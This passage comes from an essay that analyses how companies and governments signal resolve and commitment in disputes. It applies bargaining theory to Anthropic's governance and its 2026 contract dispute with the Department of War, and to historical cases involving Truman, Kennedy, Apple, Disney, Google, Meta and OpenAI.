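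Schelling's claim is therefore most plausible when the other side can see the constraint and the constraint still leaves room for a deal. The evidence comes from states and the EU, and nobody has tested whether the claim holds for companies.

### Who has to agree

A contract between a lab and a government needs no vote by the public, but several groups on each side can block it.

| Side | Ratifier | How it can block a deal | What an outsider can check |
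|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Founders and chief executive | Refuse to sign | Their earlier decisions |
| Lab | Board | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Who appoints the directors, though rarely how they voted |
| Lab | Staff | Refuse the work or leave | Open letters and departures |
| Lab | Investors | Vote, if their shares allow it, or withhold money | Company filings |
| Lab | Cloud partners | Refuse to host the product for that use | Very little, unless a contract becomes public |
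| Government | Agency | Refuse to sign, or end the contract | Contract notices and officials' statements |
| Government | President's office | Overrule the agency | Orders and public statements |
| Government | Congress | Withhold funds or legislate the terms | Bills and votes |
| Government | Courts | Strike down a punishment or an unlawful term | Rulings |

Anthropic's share structure shows why an outsider should ask who holds the votes. The company filed its plan to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. Class A, the only one on sale to the public, can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% on almost all shareholder decisions. A single Class T share lets Anthropic's Long-Term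 Benefit Trust, the body set up to oversee the company's mission, elect a majority of the board. Business partners including Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

Shareholders don't normally vote on individual contracts. Management signs them, and the board can step in. The trust has the most important formal check because it picks most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Public investors can't outvote the founders over a contract they dislike, but they can sell their shares.

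It is less clear how much the trust constrains the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist who advises the government on national security, and the head of a national security think tank. A defense official could reasonably doubt that they would veto a military contract.

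Even the power to appoint a majority of the board may not give control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the public offering. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the three chosen by shareholders, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might dissolve it.

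According to Putnam, leaders who are insulated from pressure on their own side can accept more deals, but they find it harder to claim that their own side won't let them make a concession. Just as a dictator can't convincingly blame public opinion, Anthropic's founders can't convincingly say that public shareholders forbid a deal. But insulation also lets them refuse a profitable contract without fear that investors will vote them out. Their control depends on their agreeing with one another, because if most of them can't agree how to vote the Class F share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes split the way the public shares do.

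Partners without votes can still have influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public, and that Anthropic can still request up to $10 billion more in financing from Google, subject to conditions. Because Anthropic may need that money, it has a reason to avoid quarrels that would alarm Google.

On the government side, Putnam suggests treating "the state" as a plural noun, because its senior officials usually disagree. Low-ranking negotiators can use this to their advantage by saying they have to refer everything upward, but that also makes their offers worth less to the other side. When an under secretary offers a lab new terms, the lab's lawyers have to ask whether the secretary and the president would stand behind them.

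Courts change how harmful it is to have no deal, though they don't approve deals beforehand. In August 2026, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. This made a breakdown in talks less harmful to the company, and so probably narrowed the range of terms it would accept. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government in September would have had the opposite effect.

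### Why negotiators keep threats private

Leventoğlu and Tarar conclude from their model that if public demands leave both sides worse off, both could gain by negotiating in secret. Putnam adds that a public threat can create a backlash among the other side's ratifiers, especially if they see the source as an adversary. A government's ultimatum to a lab could unite staff who had disagreed about the contract.

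Standard models of audience costs imply that leaders must threaten in public to be believed. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models the target of the threat as having an audience too. A public threat is more believable, but it also makes yielding more humiliating. A private threat has limited credibility, but it can be just as compelling because the target can yield without losing face.

An example with numbers like those in the small model of a vow shows how this can happen. A company would lose 100 if the government carried out its threat. It thinks there is a 50% chance of this after a private threat and a 70% chance after a public one, because officials would look weak if they did nothing. The company would lose 20 in support by yielding in public and nothing by yielding in private. After a private threat, it yields if it values the limit at less than 50. The threshold is the same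 after a public threat, since 70 minus 20 is 50.

The public and private threats win the same concessions, but when a company refuses, a rupture follows 70% of the time after a public threat and 50% of the time after a private one. If a company lost 30 by yielding in public, the public threat would also win fewer concessions.

Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border, in which Britain acted for Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt kept his threats of force private. In 1903 Britain was able to give way through a tribunal whose British member sided with the Americans.

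An experiment with American respondents gives some support to both views. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* finds that public and private threats both make people think a country is more likely to stand firm. Public threats did so more, but the effects were small.

### What silence can tell an outsider

Private threats can work, so someone may be making demands even when there is no public conflict. A lab that quietly drops a limit may have changed its mind, or it may have yielded to a private threat. In the second case, the lab has no reason to reveal the threat and may prefer to say it reconsidered.

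A side that stays silent may still be strong. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong actor may hide its strength while bargaining so that it can surprise its opponent if a fight breaks out. A lab may quietly prepare a lawsuit, or a department may quietly test a replacement supplier. Revealing the preparation would improve the terms now but give the other side time to respond.

Silence is more informative when a party would normally have had to speak. Publicly traded American companies must report within four business days if they sign or end a material contract outside the ordinary course of business. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the absence of such a report is some evidence that it hasn't lost a contract of that size. It is little evidence about smaller contracts or talks still under way.

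### How to tell whether a constraint is real

One objection to applying this theory to companies is that they have no voters, so when a chief executive says that the board or staff would never accept a deal, the other side has no election result to check. Putnam recognizes that government negotiators also have a reason to understate what their side would accept, and that they usually know more about their own side than their opponents do. A defense official who says that the White House would never allow a concession may be understating what it would accept.

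A lab can face real constraints at home even though it has no voters, because engineers who leave can wreck a project as surely as a legislature can reject a treaty. But an executive or official can claim such a constraint without having one, so an observer needs evidence that would be hard to produce if the constraint were invented.

The ratifier can speak directly to the other side. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to West Germany to help convince Schmidt that ending oil price controls immediately was politically impossible. An AI lab could let officials talk to its trustees or senior researchers. This is more convincing if those people don't owe their positions to the chief executive.

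Putnam also mentions submitting a trial agreement for ratification to show that it would fail. A lab could do the same by having its board vote on the government's terms. If the chief executive had argued for the deal, a rejection would be good evidence that he could not get it approved, but it would be poor evidence if he had asked the directors to reject it.

The history of the constraint also matters, because a real one sometimes stops leaders from doing what they want. If a lab's staff have already forced it to give up a contract that management wanted, an outsider has good reason to believe that they could do so again. A claimed constraint deserves less weight if management mentions staff opposition only when it wants better terms, or if an official's superiors seem to object only to concessions that he dislikes himself.

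If emails that later emerge in a lawsuit show a chief executive telling his own colleagues that the staff would revolt, he probably believed it, though the staff may still have been bluffing. Anthropic kept its two remaining limits in February 2026, so nobody found out how many of its employees would have left if it had dropped them.

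## Governments that ordered or punished companies: steel, Apple and Disney

Outsiders have seen only part of what Anthropic and the Department of War privately wanted in 2026. More is known about what each side wanted in older disputes, because memoirs, court files and official inquiries have since come out. In four American cases, a government ordered or punished a company, and the company resisted in public. Four famous cases can't show how often a theory holds, but they do show which public statements were a good guide to what happened next.

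### Truman and the steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War the US government limited wages and prices. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise, and the steel companies refused unless the government let them charge more for steel. In March 1952 a federal wage board recommended increases in pay and benefits that most people valued at 26 cents an hour. The union accepted, but the companies said they would need to charge another $12 a ton. The union called a strike for 9 April.

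Ninety minutes before the strike was to begin, President Harry Truman announced that the government would take over the steel mills and keep them running. Truman (1952), in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, said that a shutdown "must not happen." He called the companies' demand for a price increase of $12 a ton outrageous, because they already made $19.50 on every ton and the wage raise would cost them only $4 or $5. He said that the paper, brass and truck industries had all accepted being refused price increases, and that giving in to steel would end price control.

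The steel companies presented the dispute as a constitutional one. Their lawyers reached a judge's front door less than an hour after Truman finished speaking. Clarence Randall, the head of Inland Steel, accused Truman of tyranny in a broadcast the next day, and the industry paid for a publicity campaign on the abuse of presidential power.

Truman had made it harder for himself to back down on prices by telling the country what would happen if he did. He also owed something to the union, a political ally that had kept its members at work for 99 days at his request. He had less to fear from voters, because he had announced in March that he would not run again. The companies had made no promise about prices that they would break by backing down.

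In private the two sides were much closer than they sounded in public. The government had offered $4.50 a ton (Braeman, *Truman Orders Seizure of Steel Plants*, 2023), and the companies wanted at least $5.50.

| Price increase per ton | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| In public, 8 April | About $3 | $12 |
| In private, early April | $4.50 | At least $5.50 |
| Settlement, 24 July | $5.20 | $5.20 |

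The two sides were about $1 apart, though their speeches implied a gap of $9. Truman's own officials were confused too. His director of defense mobilization, Charles Wilson, left a March meeting with him believing they had agreed on a compromise of $4 to $5. Truman remembered it differently, and Wilson resigned.

The seizure was also a bargaining move. Korman writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the court case, that Truman hoped to push the companies into a quick settlement by threatening to raise wages himself while he held the mills. On 3 May he called both sides to the White House and told them that the government would be ready to order new terms of employment on Monday, and that neither side would like them (Truman 1952, *Remarks at a Meeting With Steel Industry and Labor Leaders*).

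Korman reports that the two sides quickly reached an agreement in principle and took a short break to consult their colleagues. During the break they learned that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case and had barred the government from changing wages in the meantime. When the talks resumed, the companies refused to concede anything. The negotiators and the terms were the same, and only Truman's ability to carry out his threat had changed. This is strong evidence that the companies' position depended more on their bargaining power than on a fixed view of what they could afford.

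In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) said only that the differences in those talks had been too great for a settlement. Both accounts could be true, since an agreement in principle can still fail, but only Korman's explains why this one failed when it did.

Truman had reason to think he would win in court. The Independent Institute notes that he had seized 28 other industrial properties in labor disputes in 1945 and 1946. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, an old friend, had privately told him that the courts would probably uphold the steel seizure. Taking the mills therefore seemed less risky to Truman than it did to outsiders, which makes it weaker evidence of how much he was prepared to lose.

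Holmes Baldridge, an assistant attorney general, then told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. Korman writes that this shocked nearly everyone in the administration, and Truman had to disown it. An outsider who took Baldridge's argument as a signal of Truman's position would have been wrong.

On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike the same day.

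Truman could still have asked a court to order the strikers back to work for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto. The Senate voted 49 to 30 to ask him to do so. He refused, telling Congress that an injunction would favor the companies, would take a week or two to obtain and might not work, since one had failed to reopen the coal mines in 1950. The delay became a weaker objection as the strike went on for more than seven weeks, and the Army eventually had to close its largest shell-making plant. His refusal suggests that he cared less about uninterrupted steel production than about not forcing the workers back on their old wages. His April speech had not shown this, because seizing the mills served both aims.

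On 24 July Truman announced a settlement worth 21.4 cents an hour to the workers. Although the companies had won their constitutional case, they received only the $4.50 price increase they had turned down in April, plus 70 cents for higher freight charges.

Audience cost theory fits half of this case. Truman had said in public that a large price increase would be a disaster, and he didn't grant one. But his clearest commitment was to keep the mills open, and they closed. He could blame the Court, and he told Congress that the issue was now "squarely up to you gentlemen." In Levy and colleagues' survey, a believable excuse removed the penalty for backing down, and the Supreme Court's ruling gave Truman one.

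### Kennedy and US Steel, 1962

Ten years later, the government had no wartime price controls to enforce when US Steel, the country's largest producer, announced price increases averaging $6 a ton on the evening of 10 April 1962. Most of its large rivals followed. The previous September, President John F. Kennedy had sent identical letters to the heads of the steel companies, asking them to heed "the clear call of national interest." He had also pressed the union to moderate its wage demands, and it had signed a modest contract just before US Steel's announcement.

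At a press conference the next day, Kennedy called the increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest." US Steel answered that it needed the money to modernize its plants.

Kennedy had much to lose by accepting the increase. Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy* explains that accepting it would have embarrassed him with his supporters in the labor movement, who had limited their demands at his request. If he did nothing, they would have had little reason to do so again. US Steel had less to lose by reversing the increase, because it had published a new price list and nobody would punish it for charging customers less.

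Kennedy backed his criticism with government action. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and FBI agents woke reporters in the night to ask what Bethlehem Steel's president had told his shareholders about prices. According to Crossing Wall Street's *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (2017), Kennedy also said that the Defense Department would buy only from firms that withdrew the price increase. *Steel Prices Increased* (1962), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, described almost unanimous criticism in Congress, where committees in both houses began investigations.

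On Friday 13 April Inland Steel declined to raise its prices. Crossing Wall Street gives the times of the announcements that followed: Kaiser Steel at 3:05 p.m., Bethlehem at 3:21, US Steel at 5:25 and Republic Steel at 5:57. The retreat was complete by the next day, according to the news report *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat*.

The timing suggests that US Steel gave way because its competitors were charging less. Kennedy's attack on 11 April did not stop Bethlehem's higher prices from taking effect the next day, and US Steel held out through two days of investigations and hostile headlines. It gave way about two hours after Bethlehem, the second-largest producer, did. Steel of a given grade is much the same whoever makes it, so US Steel could not expect to keep customers while charging $6 more than Bethlehem, Inland and Kaiser.

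That explains the last step, but not why the rivals held back or retreated. Officials had urged Inland's executives by phone to keep prices down, and Bethlehem built ships for the Navy, so the threat to move defense orders mattered to it. Most likely, government pressure influenced the rivals, and their decisions then influenced US Steel. Nobody can separate the effects cleanly, because so much happened in a single afternoon. Kennedy was also negotiating privately. Two of his advisers, Arthur Goldberg and Clark Clifford, met US Steel's chairman, Roger Blough, in New York that same Friday.

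Investors seem to have preferred the retreat to higher prices. Time reported that US Steel's shares had fallen to their lowest level since 1958 amid fears that the White House would declare war on business. The wider market steadied when Inland declined to raise its prices, and rose in the 15 minutes after Bethlehem gave up its increase.

The theory would have predicted this outcome. Kennedy had an organized audience that would have noticed if he backed down, while US Steel had promised nothing and stood to lose customers by holding out. But the outcome doesn't show that the company had changed its mind about prices. Within a week Kennedy said the quarrel had left no ill will toward business. A year later steel companies raised the prices of selected products, and he let them.

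### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used, but it could not guess the passcode safely because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, answered with an open letter to customers. He wrote that the FBI wanted a new version of the phone's software that would get around its security features, and that such a tool could unlock other people's phones too. The FBI's director, James Comey, replied that the case was about the victims and was not an attempt to set a precedent. In its request for the order, the government said the help it needed "can only be provided by Apple," as the policy analyst Julian Sanchez notes.

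Apple sold its phones partly on privacy, so it could have lost customers and staff by giving in voluntarily. But although Cook promised in his letter to fight the order, he did not promise to defy the courts if Apple lost. If Apple had complied after a final defeat, it would have had the same excuse that Truman had in 1952. If the FBI had dropped the case without finding another way into the phone, it would have seemed to be abandoning an investigation into a mass killing.

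On 20 March an outside company showed FBI leaders a way to unlock the phone. The government told the court the next day, and a week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. In a similar case in New York, a judge sided with Apple in February, and the government dropped its appeal in April after somebody supplied the passcode.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help to open the phone. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that a unit chief knew another way to open it and kept quiet because he wanted a court ruling against Apple. The report found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified or when the government first went to court, so officials' statements to Congress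 and the judge were accurate at the time.

The FBI had not tried everything. Its technical division had two relevant units, one that mainly examined devices in criminal cases and one that used hacking tools mainly for national security. The head of the second unit knew of a contractor that was almost 90% of the way to a solution, but he said nobody had asked him for help. He began calling contractors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government obtained the order. The contractor then prioritized the work and finished it within about a month.

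The head of the first unit had not asked outside contractors. He admitted to investigators that he was frustrated when the suit against Apple could not go on, and that he had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" The admission is good evidence of what he wanted because it reflected badly on him. The inspector general thought he may not have been interested in every possible solution, only in methods that the FBI could readily disclose in court.

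The failure to ask also had an innocent explanation. Since 2002 the Justice Department had required high-level approval before anyone used classified techniques in a criminal case, and the head of the hacking unit understood this as a "line in the sand" between classified and criminal work. The head of the other unit saw no such line. The FBI later told the inspector general that the contractor had developed the method unprompted, but this conflicted with what the head of the hacking unit said under questioning.

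The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported Apple in court, said the findings supported its suspicion that the government wanted a precedent more than access to this phone (EFF, 2018). EFF has a point about the unit chief, but the evidence about the FBI's leaders points the other way. They told the judge about the new method within a day of seeing it work, which ended their best chance of a precedent. Hiding it would have meant misleading a court, so their candor is only moderate evidence of what they wanted, but a single motive still does not fit everyone at the FBI.

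An outsider in February 2016 had no way to know any of this. As far as the inspector general could tell, officials were sincere when they said that only Apple could help, but they were wrong because they had relied on an incomplete search. Asking how they had checked their claim might have uncovered the mistake, but asking whether they believed it would not have.

The Apple case doesn't settle whether the theory of audience costs is right. Both sides had taken strong public positions and had reasons to keep them, so an observer would have predicted a long fight. But the government withdrew without conceding the legal argument, so Apple never had to decide whether to obey a final order.

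### Disney and Florida, 2022–2024

Florida punished Disney for publicly opposing a state law. In early 2022 the state's legislature was considering a bill to restrict teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in public schools. Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, at first declined to take a public position, but changed course after employees protested. On the day Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill, Disney announced that it wanted the law repealed or struck down.

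DeSantis threatened the special district around Walt Disney World, which for five decades had given the company tax benefits and a large say in local government. Myers and colleagues recount that he soon signed a bill dissolving the district. He openly gave Disney's politics as his reason.

Disney's staff had pushed the company into speaking out, so they were the most likely to object if it backed down. DeSantis was preparing to run for president and had made the fight part of his appeal to Republican voters. Voters in Myers and colleagues' experiment turned against a governor who retaliated, but DeSantis won re-election by 19 points seven months after he signed the dissolution bill. Real voters may have minded less, or they may have had other reasons to support him.

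The dissolution never took effect. It might have left neighboring counties responsible for about $1 billion of the district's debt. In February 2023 the legislature kept the district, renamed it and let the governor appoint its board. The old board had just signed agreements that gave Disney lasting control over development on its land. When the new board declared them void in April, Disney sued DeSantis and other officials in federal court, alleging that they had violated its right to free speech. The new board then sued Disney in state court.

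On 31 January 2024 federal judge Allen Winsor dismissed Disney's suit. He ruled that Disney could not sue the governor over the new board, and that lawmakers' motives were not grounds for striking down a law that was valid on its face. On 27 March Disney and the board settled the state case. Disney accepted that the old agreements were void and put its federal appeal on hold. In June they signed a 15-year development agreement under which Disney could invest up to $17 billion, and Disney dropped the appeal.

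Neither side kept all of its public position. Disney never withdrew its criticism of the law, but it stopped campaigning against it, and its next chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors in 2023 that he wanted to "quiet the noise" around the company. Disney also gave up its free speech claim. Florida kept control of the board but gave up the dissolution of the district DeSantis had signed, and it gave Disney the long-term certainty about its land the company had wanted. DeSantis had already said in August 2023 that he had moved on, and he urged Disney to drop its suit.

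This retreat was easy because Disney's original statement had only announced a goal. It had not promised to do anything by any date, so nobody could point to the day on which Disney broke its word. The theory would have predicted little resolve from a statement like that. It does less well with DeSantis, who had made his commitment into law, because his allies changed the law within a year when the original version proved expensive. Even a statute doesn't firmly tie the hands of a governor whose party controls the legislature, since the legislature can change it.

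Less of the private record has come out in the Disney case than in the other three because the suits ended before trial. It is still unclear how much the lawsuits, a new chief executive and Disney's investment plans each contributed to its change of course.

### How courts and outside options cut disputes short

In most of these disputes a third party changed the choice facing one side before anyone had suffered the full loss from holding out. In the small model of a vow, suppose that a company would lose 100 from a rupture, but that there is an even chance of a court quickly lifting the punishment and cutting the loss to 20. The expected loss is then 60, so a company that values its position at 60 or more will resist. Without the court, only a company that valued its position at 100 or more would do so. Resistance while a lawsuit is pending is therefore weaker evidence of resolve than it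 looks.

A company that values its position at between 60 and 100 should start looking for a deal if it then loses in court and most of the harm still lies ahead. Disney settled eight weeks after it lost, though other explanations are possible. DeSantis had ended his presidential campaign ten days before the ruling, so he too had less reason to keep fighting. The steel companies did the reverse in May 1952, when a favorable Supreme Court order led them to drop a deal within hours.

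Outside options other than courts work the same way. The unlocking method meant the FBI no longer needed Apple's help, at least for that phone, and Bethlehem's cheaper steel meant US Steel could not sell at its list prices. These alternatives decided both disputes, so an observer needed to ask who else could supply what the other side wanted, and not only how determined Apple or US Steel was. That is hard to answer when the parties themselves don't know, as the FBI's leaders did not.

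A court also makes it easier to retreat, because obeying a judge hardly counts as backing down. Truman gave up the mills on the day he lost, and few people could accuse him of weakness for it. Obeying an adverse ruling reveals little about whether a leader's original stand was a bluff, unless the leader had vowed to defy the courts. Filing a lawsuit doesn't reveal much either. Legal fees are small for a company the size of Disney or US Steel, and even a company that cares only moderately about the issue will sue if it has a fair chance of winning. Suing is riskier for a company that depends on the government's goodwill or contracts.

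Disputes that end this way leave reputations untested. Many people remember Apple as the company that would not unlock a phone for the FBI, but nobody knows what it would have done if the Supreme Court had ordered it to. A government or rival that relied on this reputation in a later dispute would be guessing.

The evidence is more reliable when a dispute continues after a court has ruled, as Anthropic's did after two courts reached different results. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1952, the steelworkers went without pay and the companies without sales for seven weeks, and Truman accepted wartime shortages.

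## Companies that threatened to withdraw: Google, Meta and OpenAI

An internet company can switch off a service in one country within hours, and several have threatened to do so over a law they disliked. Disney could not move its theme park out of Florida, nor could the steel companies move their mills out of Truman's jurisdiction.

A threat to leave a country is easier to check than most public vows because it names a specific act, and anyone there can see whether the service still works. Leaving also costs revenue, which analysts can often estimate. Suppose a company earns 100 a year in a country whose government passes a law the company objects to. If the company leaves, it must have considered obeying the law, including any embarrassment from backing down, at least as bad as losing 100 a year. If it stays and obeys, it must have considered that less bad than losing the 100. Outsiders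 rarely get a figure like that for how strongly a company objects to something.

The figure doesn't show whether the company objected to the expense, the principle or the precedent the law would set elsewhere. If the government amends the law first, the company never has to choose between accepting the original version and leaving.

### Google and China

Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in 2006 and agreed to leave out results that the government banned. On 12 January 2010 it announced that it would stop censoring them. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in *Google's new approach to China* (Drummond, 2010) that the decision might force the company to close Google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices. Google repeated its reasons in March in *A new approach to China* (Google, 2010). The company had traced a cyberattack on itself and more than twenty other companies to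 China, and found signs that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists.

In its January announcement, Google promised to stop censoring search results, and on 22 March it did so by sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Mainland users gained little, because the government's filters still blocked many of the results. The announcement's forecast about closing the offices turned out wrong. Google kept engineers and advertising salespeople in China, and Chinese exporters went on buying ads aimed at customers abroad.

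Google also made a concession that summer. Chinese officials objected to the automatic redirect and threatened to revoke the site's operating licence. The day before the licence expired, Google replaced the redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship reported in *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). Users then needed one extra click to reach the Hong Kong site. China renewed the licence in July.

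Analysts estimated Google's Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of nearly $24 billion worldwide. Its shares fell $2.50, or less than half a percent, to $557.50 on the day of the move, according to figures collected by China Digital Times, though investors had had ten weeks to anticipate it. The American-listed shares of Baidu, the Chinese market leader, had risen about 50% since January, so investors evidently thought Google was giving up something of value.

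The exit is therefore good evidence that in 2010 Google's leaders would give up a few hundred million dollars a year, and the growth that might have followed, to stop censoring. It is weaker evidence of their motive, since they might also have left because they were angry about the hacking or tired of trailing Baidu. But a company leaving for commercial reasons would probably have left quietly, since accusing the government put the rest of Google's Chinese business at risk.

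Eight years later the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, and had already demonstrated it to the Chinese government. Morris (2018) called the project a "profound reversal" of the company's position in 2010. By then China had about 800 million internet users, up from about 380 million, so Google was giving up a much larger market by staying out. The decision had also passed to a different chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dragonfly is therefore poor evidence that the 2010 exit was insincere, though the exit did little to predict what Google would do in 2018.

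Google had told only a few hundred employees about Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, and its leaders faced no backlash until the project leaked. Meyer (2018) describes outrage among the staff and pressure from the White House to drop it. More than 1,400 employees signed letters against the project, and Google shut it down in December 2018 (TechSpot, 2019). Many of the protesters would have opposed it regardless of Google's earlier statements. But the employees who published an open letter in November wrote that many of them had taken their jobs with Google's 2010 stand against Chinese censorship in mind. Those employees treated that stand as a commitment and punished Google for breaking it.

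In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. When reporters asked whether that ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson answered only that Google had "no plans to launch Search in China," according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate*. Unlike Google's January 2010 statement, which named something it would no longer do, this answer described current intentions, which the company could change without breaking its word.

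### Meta and payments for news

Meta has twice blocked news in a country whose government wanted it to pay publishers. The first time was in Australia, when the company was still called Facebook. A bill there would let the treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers over payment. If they couldn't agree, an arbitrator would pick one side's final offer. Facebook had warned in August 2020 that it would stop Australians from sharing news if the draft became law. It did so on 18 February 2021, hours after the lower house passed the bill, and also blanked the pages of some health departments and charities.

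Five days later the government agreed to amendments, and Facebook restored news within the week. The amendments required the treasurer to give a platform a month's notice before designating it, and to consider what it was already paying publishers. Facebook could therefore avoid arbitration by signing enough contracts with publishers it chose. It signed several, but in March 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew them.

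Facebook carried out its threat to block news in Australia, but the block was bargaining theater. The company wanted better terms and lifted the block once it got them. Because Facebook could limit its losses by restoring news at any time, the block is much weaker evidence of resolve than closing an office would be.

Google had made a threat over the same bill that would have cost it far more to carry out. In January 2021 it told Australian senators that it would have to withdraw its search engine if the bill passed unchanged. Google earned several billion Australian dollars a year from advertising there, mostly through search. By the final vote it had signed contracts with some of the largest publishers, and it never withdrew anything.

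Meta announced on the day Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023 that it would end news on Facebook and Instagram there. It began doing so on 1 August, and the block still stands more than three years later, although Google settled within months. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) reports that Google received an exemption from the law in return for C$100 million for news outlets. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes the sum as an annual payment under a five-year deal that ends in 2029.

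Part of the explanation is that news was worth very little to Meta. The company said that news made up less than 4% of what Australians saw in their feeds and less than 3% of what Canadians saw. Meta had a reason to understate the value of news, but the Canadian block tested its claim. Figures from the internet tracking firms Similarweb and Data.ai showed that Canadians used Facebook about as much in August 2023 as they had before. Officials had estimated that the law would cost Meta about C$62 million a year. If the block cost almost nothing, it made financial sense whether or not Meta objected to the law on principle. Google's search engine would be worse without news, which may be why Google paid.

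The low value of news to Facebook can't fully explain the difference between the two countries, since the company said much the same in Australia. It did care a little more about news in 2021, when it was still opening sections of licensed articles, than by late 2023, when it was closing them.

The drafting of the two laws also matters. Australia's treasurer could decline to designate a platform, so the government could promise Facebook leniency and still pass its law. Canada's act covered any platform that met its tests of size and bargaining power. To be exempt, a platform had to satisfy the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, that it supported a wide range of outlets, so a few contracts with favored publishers would not be enough. Australia's bill was also still before parliament when Facebook acted, so changing it took days. Canada had already passed its law, and its government responded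 to Meta by suspending government advertising on the company's platforms, worth about C$10 million a year.

Ottawa could still compromise, though. It let Google make one payment to one body, and the C$100 million was well below officials' first estimate of C$172 million. Meta could probably have gotten a similar arrangement, so the wording of the act explains only why a deal was harder to reach.

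Meta also had to think about other governments. Canada had modeled its act on the Australian law, and by 2023 the US Congress and the California legislature had considered similar bills, and Meta had made the same threat in response. If places with ten times as many users as Canada had passed such laws at the same price per user, Meta would have owed about C$620 million a year. A long block in Canada showed other governments what to expect. This explanation fits the facts, but so does the simpler one that Meta didn't need the news, and an outsider can't tell how much concern about precedent influenced its decision.

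Meta and the Canadian government may now be close to a deal. On 17 November 2026 Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that they had nearly reached one before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, would say only that the discussions were confidential. Earlier in November, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, Rachel Curran, said she hoped to restore news by the end of the year, "very likely" through the trade talks. The blogger Nick Heer suspects a pressure tactic, in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026).

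If the reported terms are right, the long block is about to win Meta almost everything it wanted in 2023. Meta would owe nothing under the act, and MediaPolicy.ca points out that it was going to seek licences for its AI products anyway. It already has such licences with Reuters and News Corp, among others, but none in Canada. Its need for articles for its AI may be one reason it wants to settle now. However, the report relies on one person, who may have wanted to help the deal or to stop it. Paul Deegan of the publishers' association News Media Canada thinks the report is only a rumor, because the half-dozen Canadians who would know aren't talking.

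Miller also faces pressure at home. On 2 December the union Unifor, which represents media workers, published a letter urging him to reject any deal that brings in less than Google's C$100 million a year (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, Unifor 2026). Even a block as visible as Meta's can be incomplete. The letter noted that news still finds its way onto Meta's platforms, and MediaPolicy.ca adds that Meta lets some minor outlets post news agency stories every day and that a legal complaint about this had been waiting at the CRTC for 290 days.

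### OpenAI and the European Union

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters during a tour of European capitals that the company would "try to comply" with the law (Malay Mail, 2023) but could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to. He also told Reuters that the draft amounted to overregulation but he had heard it was "going to get pulled back." Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn.

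Strictly speaking, both statements could be true. Altman's warning applied only if OpenAI could not comply with the law, and only OpenAI could judge whether that was the case. He gave no date, and the law's text was not yet final. Facebook, by contrast, had specified in its warning to Australia what it would do and what event would trigger it.

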